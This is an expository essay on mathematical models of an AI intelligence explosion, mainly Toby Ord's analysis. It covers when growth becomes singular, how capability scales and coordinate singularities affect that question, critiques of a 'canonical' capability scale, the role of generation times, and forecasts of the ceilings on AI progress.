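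If doubling researchers' speed has the same effect as doubling their number, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 and the 0.19 implied by Anthropic's calculation are both rough estimates of λα. Growth accelerates if β is below 0.55 under the first estimate, but only if β is below 0.19 under the second.

### Which measures agree about a singularity

A power law is a convenient assumption, but Ord asks what happens if progress follows any positive function, dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the time needed to climb from the current level A₀ to infinity:

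t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞.

Growth is singular exactly when this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², the integral equals 1/A₀. For f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, it is infinite. For f(A) = A log A, growth is doubly exponential, but the integral is still infinite. So growth can be faster than exponential without being singular, which is impossible when f(A) is a single power of A.

Changing the capability scale doesn't change the time growth takes between two levels, but it can change the integral's upper limit. If infinity on one scale corresponds to infinity on the other, the integral up to infinity is the same on both, so a singularity occurs at the same time on both scales or on neither.

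Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. The measure A, its square and its logarithm are all similar, so researchers studying a singularity can use any of them.

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the choice of scale. If A grows doubly exponentially, log A grows exponentially and log log A grows linearly. Ord gives the example of a measure A that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and log A grows only quadratically. A is finite on every date, although many people would see the first three months as the start of a singularity.

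Data from a limited period also cannot show whether growth is singular, because the integral depends on f at every level up to infinity. Faster progress at some levels can offset slow progress at others. Even a perfect measurement showing that Anthropic's pace had doubled would not settle the question.

### A singularity that is only an artefact

Some measures are not similar, and then one can become infinite while the other does nothing unusual. Let A = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T, and let B = A/(1 + A). This is a smooth rescaling, and B always ranks systems in the same order as A. A little algebra gives B = 1/(T + 1 − t). With T = 4, the two measures develop as follows:

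| Year | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 3.9 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 4 | infinite | 1 |
| 4.5 | undefined | 2 |

Both measures obey the same equation, dx/dt = x². Two researchers, each fitting the equation to data from one of the measures, would find the same exponent but predict singularities a year apart. In year 4, when the first measure becomes infinite, the second is 1 and still rising, and its higher values describe systems too capable for the first scale to represent.

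Physicists call this a *coordinate singularity*. Ord's example is the edge of a black hole, where Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates, not the black hole.

An infinite time horizon would be an artefact of this kind. In METR's formula, with b = 1, a model's odds of completing an eight-hour task equal its horizon divided by eight hours. If we call this ratio A, the model's probability of success is B = A/(1 + A). When the horizon becomes infinite, the probability of success reaches 100% for tasks of every length. So forecasters who extend METR's curve to infinity at some date are predicting that AI will then do this kind of task without mistakes.

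Ord notes that such a system, though a remarkable achievement, might still be poor at learning from few examples, learning continually or creative work. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less compute. He raises a similar doubt about effective compute, because even an unlimited amount might not help much on tasks whose answers no program can check.

### Jafari and colleagues' canonical scale

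One could try to avoid these problems by agreeing on a single scale. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, define a "canonical" capability score from losses on a fixed set of benchmarks. For one benchmark, the score is

I = ln(loss at a reference date / current loss),

and for several it is a weighted average. The score is 0 at the reference date and rises by 1 whenever the loss falls by a factor of e. They then propose to detect a runaway by estimating the *elasticity*, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when I rises by 1%. An elasticity above 1 that lasts counts as evidence of a coming singularity.

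They state that the elasticity doesn't change if we multiply every score by a positive constant or add a constant to it. This is true of multiplication but not of addition. Suppose I = e^t, so that the speed equals the score and the elasticity is 1. At t = 0, the score and the speed are both 1. If we add 1 to every score, a 1% rise in the new score, from 2 to 2.02, goes with a 2% rise in the speed, from 1 to 1.02, so the elasticity is 2. If we subtract 0.5 instead, the elasticity is 0.5. Adding a constant can move the elasticity to either side of the threshold.

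The canonical scale fixes the constant by setting the score to zero at the reference date, but that date is also a choice. If I = e^t − 1, which is the exponential e^t with a different zero, the elasticity is 0.63 at t = 1. It is undefined at the reference date, t = 0, because zero has no logarithm.

Jafari and colleagues also state, without proof, that the elasticity stays the same under any strictly monotone rescaling of the individual losses. If that were true, every smoothly rising curve would have the same elasticity, since a suitable rescaling can turn any of them into any other.

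Their claim about singularities is sounder. Adding a constant can't turn an infinite score into a finite one, and their condition for a singularity is essentially the same integral as Ord's. But the canonical scale is poorly suited to detecting one. In the example where loss falls from 2.7 towards a floor of 1.7 nats, the score I can never exceed ln(2.7/1.7), or about 0.46. If the loss has no such floor, as with an error rate that can fall to zero, I becomes infinite when the system stops making errors on the benchmark, which is again an artefact.

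Their definition of a singularity also includes cases where progress becomes infinitely fast at a finite level of intelligence, but this too depends on the choice of scale. For example, if I = 1 − √(T − t), the speed becomes infinite as I reaches 1. On the scale 1 − (1 − I)², which ranks systems in the same order up to that level, progress continues at a constant rate.

### How long each loop takes

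The equations so far assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. In reality, a better system has to be designed, trained and deployed before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an intelligence explosion in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before. AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those computers themselves. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. In this model, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

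Ord proves that the shrinking is essential. Let Tₙ be the duration of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to A. Growth is singular if and only if

- the durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum.

If the loop durations have an infinite sum, only finitely many loops finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date. If the durations have a finite sum, infinitely many loops finish within that time, and A passes every level provided that the gains add up to infinity.

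Growth can be singular, with A becoming infinite in a finite time, only if the loop times have a finite sum, however large the gain per loop. Suppose the nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has about 620 digits after four loops, or 2.1 years, yet growth is not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Suppose instead that the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, but A becomes infinite only after about 100 years, and after 50 years it has increased by just 69. Knowing whether growth is singular therefore does little to help us predict how fast it would be during the years we care about.

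This result asks very little of a capability scale. The condition on durations doesn't mention A at all, so people who disagree about how to measure intelligence can check it with a calendar. If no loop can ever take less than a week, growth cannot be singular on any scale that gives every system a finite number. (A time horizon fails this requirement if some system never makes a mistake.)

Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time because it depends on the size of each gain as well as how long each generation takes. Suppose each generation takes a year and squares the score, from 2 to 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from twelve months to six and then three, and keeps falling towards zero, but there is no singularity. If capability is measured as log₂(score) instead, the same systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the doubling time is always a year, while the generation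 time is a year on both scales.

Eth and Davidson think training runs could keep getting shorter if developers used part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs fit into 20 months. But if a run can't take less than a week, the first 21 runs take almost 18 months, and after that there are 52 a year. Progress would still be very fast, but A would stay finite.

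Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new chipmaking technology can take decades to develop, and a better training process can take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects gains from such a fast loop to run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

Deciding what counts as a loop is difficult. A company may improve its tools daily and its main model twice a year, and some improvements have no clear generations. But Ord's argument doesn't strictly need separate steps. If the speed of progress depends continuously on how good the systems were a fixed time ago, say a week, then this week's speed depends only on levels that systems have already reached. A is therefore finite at the end of this week and, by the same reasoning, at the end of every later week. The important quantity is the shortest delay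 in a loop that can sustain growth indefinitely, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### Limits that come before infinity

Any real explosion would eventually stop. Capability has a ceiling whichever scale is used, though a scale such as the odds of success may assign that ceiling an infinite value. Ord lists several possible ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics, the best neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm, and the training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills. An explosion could also stall early because of a weakness in the AI that started it.

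Jafari and colleagues try to derive limits on AI progress from physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can process only so much information per second. They multiply this rate by the capability gained per bit, which depends on the capability scale. They also have to assume that this gain doesn't rise too steeply as systems improve, so a cap on power does not by itself rule out a singularity in their model.

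Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI fully automates AI research. In their model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at their median of 1.2, it falls to 1, where progress stops accelerating, after a sixth of the doublings. With a ceiling twelve factors of ten away, progress would accelerate for the first hundredfold improvement and then slow down.

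Davidson and Houlden conclude that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They define a year of progress as a tenfold increase in effective compute, so these forecasts are about efficiency. To draw conclusions about capability, they also make an assumption about intervals on the capability scale, namely that each doubling of effective compute will continue to improve capability by as much as it has in recent years.

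They illustrate the result by estimating that six years' worth of progress, starting from the level of a top human expert, would put the AI about three times as far above that expert as the expert is above the median one. They assume the median expert at a leading AI company ranks about thousandth in the world, or three factors of ten from the top. Greenblatt guesses that six years of progress is worth eight factors of ten in rank, which makes the ratio 8/3, or about 2.7. This treats every tenfold improvement in rank as an equal step in ability, even above the best human, where there are no people to rank. A rescaling that kept every human's score but compressed all higher scores could make the gap arbitrarily small.
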